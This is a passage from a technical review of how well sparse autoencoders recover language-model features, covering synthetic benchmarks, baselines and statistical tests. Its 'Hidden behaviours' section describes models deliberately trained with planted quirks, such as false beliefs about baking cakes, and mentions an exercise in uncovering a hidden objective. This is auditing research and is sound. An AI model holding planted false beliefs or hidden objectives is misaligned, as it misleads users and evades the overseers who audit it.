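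The task is close to the limit for any decoder. The compressed-sensing bound on the number of dimensions needed grows as *k* log(*M*/*k*). Here 20 × ln(160) is about 101, before any constant factor, and the layer has 100 dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues) found in simulations that recovery became reliable at about twice this quantity, which would be 203 dimensions here. Even a decoder that knew all the true directions would therefore probably misidentify the active features on many examples.

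A linear readout does worse. Interference in this layer has a variance of about 20/100, or a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly three times that of the idealised layer. A probe that points exactly along a feature of size 1, with a cut-off that allows false alarms on 1 example in 160, would detect about 40 percent of the feature's occurrences, and fewer than a third of its firings would be correct. TopK's 99.9 percent therefore measures only direction recovery. Training can average over many examples to find a direction, but the encoder must identify the active features from a single vector.

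When features had unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance and recovered almost only the most common features. If each design recovered features strictly in order of frequency, one that recovered 8 percent of them would find only those present in at least about 1 example in 35, which account for about 55 percent of all occurrences. TopK recovered 43 percent, which would include features present in as few as 1 example in about 1,100 and account for about 99 percent of occurrences. TopK therefore misses most of the features but finds the directions behind nearly all of the activity.

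### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual scores for real models would expose a similar failure. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
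- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, and only the cut-offs and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

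| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description which texts activate it. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time for the trained SAE and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found the network's features.

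Their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the SAEs with the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close on all the scores. In their significance tests across two models, the trained SAEs were clearly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, which training can point anywhere. A latent could therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while the best of 73,728 random directions in that layer would reach about 0.09. The baselines show that the scores do a poor job of separating good dictionaries from bad ones, but not that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present the result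 as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with some of the structure of real text. On average, 34 features are active on each example. The most common feature is present on up to 40 percent of examples, and the frequencies fall along a Zipf-like curve. Each feature has an average strength between 4 and 5, and its strength varies across examples.

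About two thirds of the features, 10,880, belong to 128 family trees, each with three levels below its root. Each parent has up to four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, only one child of a parent can be present at a time, and the child's strength rises and falls with the parent's. The trees imitate nested concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". To add weaker correlations across the whole set, the generator draws one random number per feature, with correlations between the numbers, and counts a feature as present if its number exceeds a cut-off set by the feature's frequency.

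Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on real networks probably have fewer latents than the network has features. They trained five SAE designs on 200 million examples each, with 15 to 45 active latents and five random seeds per setting. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest MCC and F1 but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed them best but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly to each other, and fell between those two designs on reconstruction and on MCC and F1.

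The best SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, with a recall of 0.968 and a precision of 0.980. The vectors therefore contain enough information for a linear readout to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs did. Allowing more active latents raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision, and no setting brought an SAE close to the probes.

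Averages over latents don't show how recall depends on a feature's frequency. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* treats the 4,096 most common features as roughly the ones that the SAEs learn. If so, recall by a dedicated latent is close to zero for the other 12,288, whatever the dictionary's average F1. SAEs also miss rare features because training is difficult. In Vafaii and colleagues' test, the standard designs did badly on rare features even with a latent for every feature.

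Matching pursuit did poorly here with 4,096 latents, although it detected rare features well in that test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a likely reason when they narrowed the layer from 1,536 dimensions to 256, which increases interference. The other designs explained less variance as the layer narrowed, but matching pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell. Matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between directions to fit the rest of the vector. A narrow dictionary leaves more to fit, because most features have no latent.

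For every design, increasing how much each feature's strength varied between examples raised MCC, which measures direction recovery, and lowered F1, which measures activation recovery. Very strong occurrences make a feature's direction easier to find, but very weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four designs on the benchmark and got a different ranking. The table gives the average best cosine similarity between true features and latents for SAEs with 20 and 100 active latents.

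| SAE design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here and first in the other study, which did not include TopK. The studies used different scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a procedure for reviving inactive Matryoshka latents, which helped most when few latents were active. Rankings of SAE designs on artificial data therefore depend on how well each team tuned the designs.

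### Whether the encoder or the dictionary fails

An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so a low score could be due to either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two by including sparse coding, which has no learned encoder. It solves for the latent values of each activation vector separately, as compressed-sensing decoders do. It starts with every value at zero, then repeatedly adjusts all of them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero. It uses either the true dictionary or one learned from the data by alternating between computing values and improving directions.

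In their data, each example contains *k* of the *M* features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether feature 1 is present with a strength above 0.5. Feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A method that detects feature 1 partly through the features it occurred with in training will do well on familiar combinations and fail on new ones.

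They compared a linear probe on the activation vectors, four SAE designs, and sparse coding with the true dictionary and with a learned dictionary. They fitted a logistic regression to the values each unsupervised method recovered, so that every method had the same help from labels. They also computed an MCC, which here compares recovered strengths with true strengths instead of directions.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding answered about 97 percent of the new combinations correctly for every number of features from 50 to 10,000, so superposition does not by itself make new combinations unreadable. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding reached 92 percent for up to 500 features, compared with 83 percent for the linear probe. With more features, the learned dictionary got worse and sparse coding fell behind the probe. At 10,000 features, sparse coding with the learned dictionary had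 an MCC of about 0.3. It scored similarly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the learned dictionary caused the errors, not the change in combinations.

More training data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the MCC of sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. The SAEs did worse than the linear probe at every sample size.

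The most informative experiment kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with sparse coding. The search started from zero in one version and from the SAE encoder's output in another. Neither version meaningfully improved recovery. Since sparse coding works well with the true directions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE's directions are the main problem. The SAE encoders were also poor.

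Sparse coding does not solve dictionary learning either. At 5,000 features, its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its MCC was similar to that of the SAEs. Dictionary learning is therefore the obstacle for both kinds of method at larger scales. These results are hard to reconcile with TopK's near-perfect recovery of 3,200 directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Feature strengths in that test were all near 1, while here features often occur at low strength. The amount of training data may also have differed.

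Sparse coding has a small advantage on real activations. Across the eight text-classification datasets, probes on sparse-coding values from Gemma 2 2B averaged 95.79 percent accuracy, against 94.63 for a TopK SAE and 95.62 for probes on the raw activations. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. These datasets do not withhold any combinations of concepts, and according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark does. The main failure in the artificial experiment therefore remains untested on real text.

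### What the training objective rewards

Better optimisation would not help if the objective favours the wrong answer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact solution for a simplified SAE that has no offsets, no sparsity penalty, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. If the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a dictionary of exactly the true directions minimises the reconstruction error, but the latents' values can still be wrong.

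In one example, three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent computes its own feature's strength minus half the sum of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The SAE sets the negative value to zero and returns 0.3, 0 and 0. It misses two of the three features and recovers the other at less than half its true strength, even though its dictionary matches the true directions exactly.

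The encoder causes only part of this loss. Because the three directions add up to zero, as in Shi and colleagues' example, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same vector as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Without noise and with a small enough penalty, sparse coding would return very nearly 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which detects two of the three features. It would miss the third because of the superposition itself. The SAE detects only one, because its one-step encoder also misses the second.

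Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE fully recovers the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an example with any active feature almost always has exactly one, so features don't interfere. Language models seem to be far from this limit, since the Sonnet dictionaries had up to 300 latents active on a token. The theorem also assumes that no two features have a positive overlap. At most 2*d* directions in *d* dimensions can meet this condition. That is 8,192 in the idealised layer, so the proof cannot cover a million features there. The theorem does not rule out approximate recovery with many active features, which the supervised probes on SynthSAEBench achieved.

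As a remedy, they propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to entries of the activation vector that mix more features. In their experiments, this made latents more specific and easier to interpret, but it cannot restore information the layer has already lost.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) traces several failures to the training objective, even with unlimited data. It analyzes how much of the activation vectors a candidate latent could explain after clearing the sparsity threshold. This can favor merging features into one latent. For example, suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have size 1 and are equally common, and the dictionary has room for only one latent. With the Sonnet penalty in the idealised layer, a latent reduces the loss by the square of the amount by which its reading exceeds 0.39.

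| Latent direction | Reading when A occurs alone | Reading when B occurs alone | Reading when both occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Midway between A and B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

When the features always occur separately, the latent along A reduces the loss more, because the midway latent barely exceeds the threshold. When A and B occur together in more than about a fifth of their occurrences, the midway latent reduces the loss more. Even when they occur together less often, tilting the latent slightly from A towards B reduces the loss further. The best single latent then matches neither feature exactly, and better training would not change this.

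The paper finds that the objective can favor splitting in the same way. Absorption arises differently, because each latent already in the dictionary changes what remains for the next one to explain. This may also explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds end up with different dictionaries, since an early difference changes all the later choices. The paper concludes that direction recovery and activation recovery coincide only under particular conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event on which a latent fires. The limits of an ordinary one-step encoder add to the gap between the two.

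### How far artificial data resembles a language model

The artificial layers differ from a real one in several ways that affect detection. The table compares them with the idealised layer, whose numbers are guesses. The second-to-last column divides *k* ln(*M*/*k*) by the number of dimensions, so a higher value means recovery is harder.

| Data | Features per dimension | Active features per dimension | *k* ln(*M*/*k*) ÷ *d* | Rarest feature |
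|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 32 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1 in 160, or 1 in 316,000 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 features | 2 | 0.21 | 0.49 | about 1 in 10 |
| SynthSAEBench | 21 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Idealised layer | 244 | 0.024 | 0.22 | target: 1 in 100,000 |

Recovery may be easier on more realistic data, so failure in this test is weak evidence that the same SAE would fail on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only make recovery harder, because their features are independent and real ones are correlated. But the table shows that their layer has about eight times as many active features per dimension as the idealised layer, which makes interference much stronger. Prieto and colleagues also found that correlations can make features easier to read.

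SynthSAEBench is more realistic. It describes itself as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work when some are not. SynthSAEBench estimates that the largest overlaps between its features are similar to those among a billion features in a layer as wide as Gemma 2 2B's. It also reproduces patterns seen in real SAEs: Matryoshka SAEs do better than designs that reconstruct better, JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. The benchmark's design does not directly include these patterns, so they are better evidence of realism than the hierarchy and correlations that it does include.

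The number of missed features may differ despite agreement on these patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are. They also acknowledge that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to model. The benchmark has no curved features, such as the circle that represents the days of the week.

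It is also hard to check whether a result on artificial data carries over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs did not clearly outperform their frozen baselines on Gemma, and concluded that TopK had succeeded on artificial data only because the set-up was simple. But they based this on the same scores that they had found did not establish feature recovery. TopK also kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial data includes correlated and hierarchical features.

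The largest remaining difference is the range of frequencies. Even the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is far more common than the concepts that are barely frequent enough to appear in Sonnet's largest dictionary. Researchers could narrow this gap with the existing SynthSAEBench generator, which can handle a million features at about 7,000 examples per second. At that rate, 100 million examples would take about four hours to generate, and a feature present in 1 example in 100,000 would occur about 1,000 times among them.

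## Measuring missed features in real language models

Researchers know all the features in artificial data but not in a language model, so they estimate a model's missed features indirectly. They compare a dictionary with human-annotated concepts, study the part of the activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct, or plant a signal or behaviour and check whether the method finds it.

### Annotated concepts

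The simplest approach is to check whether each concept in a labelled set has a latent that fires on the same inputs. The share of concepts without such a latent estimates how much the dictionary lacks. The 60 percent figure for the London boroughs came from this kind of test. There are only 32 boroughs, so even if they were a random sample of similar concepts, the true share could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent.

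In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn an image into a vector. One of their datasets contains bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. They counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero and computed its F1 against each attribute's labels.

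Because feature splitting can spread one concept over several latents, they also let up to three latents represent an attribute. They pick the latent that matches best, set aside the labelled images on which it fires, and look for another latent to cover the rest. The group fires if any of its members does. Groups scored higher than single latents in every SAE design. A group can represent a broad concept by combining narrow latents, but not a concept like New York City if it is identified only when several broad latents fire together. The test could count such a concept as missing even though the dictionary identifies it.

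Wide dictionaries also match concepts by chance. An SAE with random weights scored higher when it had more latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted its score from the score of a trained SAE of the same size.

One of the failures Klotz and colleagues show is "purple underparts", an attribute few birds in the collection have. None of the four images that most strongly activated the chosen latents had purple underparts. They say the SAE had too few examples to learn a latent for it. This fits the frequency threshold in Sonnet, but the evidence is one attribute in one SAE. That SAE also had only 256 latents, fewer than the attributes on the list.

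Other apparent failures came from the labels. For "orange upperparts", most of the retrieved birds had orange undersides, so the latents had detected the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", at least one retrieved bird had stripes that the annotators had not recorded.

If no SAE latent matches a concept, the model itself may not represent it, which linear probes can help to check. Probes on the same image vectors scored well above all the SAEs, so the vectors contained information about the attributes that the latents did not isolate. But the estimate covers only the annotated attributes, and the attributes people notice may be a poor sample of what a network represents.

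### The part of the activation that an SAE fails to rebuild

Subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the activation vector leaves an error vector, which contains any feature that no latent reproduces. Researchers can study this error without a list of concepts to look for.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this error a linear formula could predict from the activation vector. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted regressions on 150,000 and tested them on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the regressions explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length and 15 to 72 percent of the error vector. The abstract gives these figures as over 90 percent and about half.

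The result for length shows that an SAE does badly on particular kinds of token, which a linear readout can identify. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The result for the vector suggests that the SAEs leave large groups of directions mostly unlearned. Engels and colleagues found that the regression was not merely correcting latent values that the SAE had made too small.

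Widening the dictionary shrank the error, and the regression could predict a smaller share of what remained. In the middle layers, with a fixed number of active latents, the unpredictable part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance. Since only the predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, they infer that it contains most of the features a larger SAE would learn.

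The idealised layer provides a check on this inference. Suppose the missing features cause a fifth of the layer's variance, have random directions and account for the whole error. They then cause a fifth of the variance in every direction, so the best linear prediction of the error is a fifth of the activation vector. This prediction explains only a fifth of the error's variance. The other four fifths, or 16 percent of the layer's variance, would look nonlinear.

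An error made entirely of missing features can still be hard to predict linearly. But if a wider SAE halved the missing share, the nonlinear part would drop from 16 to 9 percent of the variance. Engels and colleagues saw no comparable drop, so evenly spread missing features probably don't cause most of the nonlinear error.

Further experiments support the distinction between linear and nonlinear error. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less accurately than one trained on the linear error, and its latents were less interpretable. Searching for better latent values on each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the encoder probably isn't its main cause. Linear maps from the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it more. Both kinds of error raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

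Neither part measures how many features are missing. In the idealised layer, if 20 percent of the variance is left over, the leftover has a squared length of 20 per token, which could come from very different numbers of features.

| Possible source of the leftover | Number needed |
|---|---|
| A direction that varies on every token, with a variance of 20 | 1 |
| Features of size 1, each present on 1 token in 1,000 | 20,000 |
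| Features of size 1, each present on 1 token in 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Features of size 0.5, each present on 1 token in 10,000 | 800,000 |

Some of the leftover can also come from features that do have latents, if those latents fail to fire or fire too weakly. The leftover can therefore show that a dictionary is incomplete and which tokens it does worst on.

### Signals of known strength

A researcher can plant a signal in a known location at several known strengths, rerun the whole analysis for each strength, and record how often the analysis finds the signal. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest strength that the analysis finds in a stated share of runs, often 80 percent. If the analysis finds nothing in the real data, that rules out only effects at least this large.

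Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, applied this idea to AeroIntent, a benchmark in which models infer a drone's intent from video. They asked whether image models' features encode how fast the drone is approaching or receding. In one test, they standardised the 512 numbers that an image network produced for each video, kept the first two principal components and fitted a regression. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the true speeds.

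The test had little power to find more, because the 176 videos showed only 22 flight paths, each rendered with eight drone set-ups. They carried about as much information as 31 independent videos. Su and Zhang simulated signals of different strengths and shuffled whole flight paths instead of single videos. After correction for seven tests, the minimum detectable effect was a correlation of 0.599. A simpler test that treated the flight paths as independent results would have given 0.369. Tokens from the same document also resemble each other, so a language-model study that shuffles single tokens will likewise underestimate its minimum detectable effect.

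They then planted a synthetic signal to check the simulation. In the aligned version, they gave the signal to the regression as a third input beside the two principal components. The test found the signal at least as often as the simulation had predicted. At a correlation of 0.45, for example, it found the signal in 58 percent of runs, though the simulation had predicted none.

In the orthogonal version, they added the signal to the 512 numbers before the standardisation and the PCA. The test missed it at every strength from 0.20 to 0.80, although the signal's own correlation with the speed reached 0.79. The two components that the PCA kept did not include the signal, and giving it up to 500 times more variance did not help, because standardisation rescales every input to the same variance. The test should have found a signal this strong according to the simulation's figure, but that figure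 applied only to signals inside the part of the space that the regression could read.

For an SAE, a signal planted along an existing decoder direction is like the aligned version, because the dictionary already has a latent for it. A signal planted in a new direction tests what the fixed dictionary misses. To learn whether training would give such a feature a latent, a researcher has to plant it in the activations before training the SAE. Each test requires a full training run, although one run can include many planted features of different sizes and frequencies.

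The number of planted features limits how strong a conclusion the test supports. If an SAE finds all 20 features planted at some size and frequency, it could still be missing up to 14 percent of such features, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent, it would have to find 59 out of 59. Planted features may also be easier to find than real ones, since a feature planted in a random direction has no broader or narrower related features that could absorb it or merge with it.

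### Hidden behaviours

Researchers can also train a model to behave oddly, then test whether an interpretability method reveals the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about a billion parameters to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

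They tested a published SAE with 16,384 latents on 12 versions of Google's Gemma 3 1B, seven with the Italian food quirk and five with the submarine quirk. They ran each version on 50 prompts unrelated to its quirk and listed up to 150 latents whose activity had risen most compared with the original model. A language model then judged whether each latent's published description was related to the quirk, and the score was the share of listed latents judged relevant.

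Some latents will seem relevant by chance, so Szablewski and colleagues also applied each quirk's judge to models with the other quirk. The seven resulting control scores should contain only noise. The researchers fitted a heavy-tailed bell curve to these scores and used its 95th percentile as the noise floor.

Only one of the 12 versions scored above its floor (0.062 against 0.057). The highest score for the Italian food quirk was 0.070, below that quirk's floor of 0.075. With floors set at the 95th percentile, at least one of 12 independent scores would exceed its floor by chance 46 percent of the time. The floors are also uncertain, because seven scores are too few to fit a curve reliably. Some floors were higher than every control score, and others were lower than several.

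The SAE did better on prompts about the quirk's topic. All five submarine versions scored above the floor on them, but only one of the Italian food versions did, and only on one of two measures. To choose these prompts, a researcher must already know roughly what the quirk is about. Without the comparison to the original model, even the original model scored above the floor, so finding that submarine latents fire on military prompts does not reveal a quirk.

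This kind of test measures whether the whole procedure works, but not which step fails. The quirk may have been inactive on the unrelated prompts, where the trained models showed it only 0.14 percent of the time on average. The dictionary may also have lacked a suitable latent, or had one with a poor description. Szablewski and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one dictionary, its published descriptions and models of this size.

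The rate of misses also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles identified a planted quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of a model that already had it, even though the quirk appeared about equally often in both. In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, teams that had SAEs among their tools uncovered a hidden objective. Szablewski and colleagues warn that common ways of planting behaviours may make them unrealistically easy to find.

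### Searching through thousands of latents

A search through a whole dictionary will turn up some latents that match a property by luck. Among 24,576 latents with no connection to the property, a test at the 5 percent level would flag about 1,230. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, leaving about 2 in a million for each latent. A latent's score must then be at least 4.75 standard deviations from the value expected by chance, instead of 1.96. This cut-off rises slowly with dictionary size, and would be 5.45 for a million latents.

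Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran such a search on the small language model GPT-2. They gave it 300 sentences to complete, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61. They tested which of an SAE's 24,576 latents had different average values on the failures and the successes. After a correction almost identical to Bonferroni's, 146 latents differed significantly.

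The correction limits false alarms but makes misses more likely. The table shows what a search can detect with 61 failures and 239 successes. The first three rows use the bell curve. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test was slightly stricter.

| | One latent tested | 24,576 latents tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, in standard deviations | 1.96 | 4.75 |
| Difference in averages found half the time | 0.28 | 0.68 |
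| Difference in averages found 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Failures needed from a latent that never fires on successes | 2 | 8 |

The differences in the middle rows are in units of the latent's standard deviation. The last row uses an exact test on whether the latent fires. A latent that detected the cause of five failures with no false alarms would not pass the corrected test. A weaker correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, so it misses fewer real effects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the stricter correction because they planned to interpret each latent by hand.

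Passing the test doesn't show that a latent explains the failures. The latent with the largest difference, whose published description was "cryptographic keys", fired on sentences in which somebody hands over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, and removing the latent's contribution lowered accuracy on them from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the sentences with keys, only 5 latents passed. Part of that drop comes from lower sensitivity, because with only 19 failures left, a latent needed a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations to pass half the time.

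The failure rate on the keys was between 75 and 93 percent in all five sets of 300 sentences, but the "cryptographic keys" latent ranked first in only one. Several latents had almost equal differences in the original sample, so small changes in the sentences could reorder them. Reporting only the top latent from one sample would have missed others that tracked the failures nearly as well. A linear probe on the raw activations predicted the failures as well as the best 100 latents did, with an AUC of 0.929 compared with 0.927.

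### Null baselines and positive controls

A test's noise floor can also be too high for it to detect any feature. Researchers can check for this by comparing the test's score on a feature known to be present (a positive control) with its score when there is nothing to find (a null baseline). If the positive control scores below the null baseline, a low score on a new feature is not evidence that the feature is absent.

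*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test on the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The test measured how much of a direction's length lies inside a three-dimensional space that represents moral content, using activations at the formatting token just before the model's answer. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson used moral directions that had not helped define the space. These scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the top 5 percent of random directions scored above 0.557. Without this control, a researcher could have wrongly concluded from another direction's low score that it had nothing to do with moral content.

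This happened because the activations at this token vary in few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals the number of dimensions if the variance is uniform and approaches 1 if one component dominates. Here it was 14.7, in a layer with thousands of dimensions. With so few effective dimensions, any direction drawn to match the activations overlaps strongly with a three-dimensional space.

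Two other models had a different problem because, in each, a single entry of the activation vector accounted for much of the variance (59 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B). Random directions drawn to match these activations nearly all pointed towards the dominant entry, so they overlapped with almost any space that included part of it. For Qwen, the 95th percentile of the null baseline was 0.92, so real directions could barely exceed it. Rescaling every entry to the same variance before drawing the random directions removed most of the problem.

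Reblitz-Richardson's evidence comes from one research programme on four models, and he established each failure on only one or two of them. But the check applies widely. For an SAE, a positive control could be a common feature that a labelled probe detects easily. If the search through the latents can't find that feature, its failure to find a rare one is not evidence about the rare one.

### Whether benchmark scores track quality

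The tests with a perfect oracle and with partly random SAEs showed that standard benchmark scores are at best a partial guide to how many features a dictionary misses.

Klotz and colleagues found similar problems in image models. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using three existing scores and their own. The first existing score measures whether inputs that activate the same latent resemble each other, and it hardly changed between the three conditions. The second measures how well a predictor can link latents to attributes, and it distinguished the conditions on photographs of everyday scenes but not of birds. The third measures whether inputs close together in the model's space stay close after encoding, and the untrained SAE scored better than the trained ones. The first two scores were designed for single latents, so averaging them over a dictionary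 may partly explain their poor results.

Scores based on annotated concepts fell sharply for the untrained SAE and the random activations. To check whether the matched latents followed their concepts, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, or to remove one object from a scene. They then measured how often latents matched to the new attribute started firing and latents matched to the old one stopped.

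For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird images, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all SAE designs and sizes, the two scores were positively correlated on birds. On everyday scenes, the scores were nearly uncorrelated when Klotz and colleagues matched groups of latents, and negatively correlated when they matched single latents. The edited images are also imperfect, as the researchers rejected about 11 percent of a sample of bird images that had passed their automatic filter.
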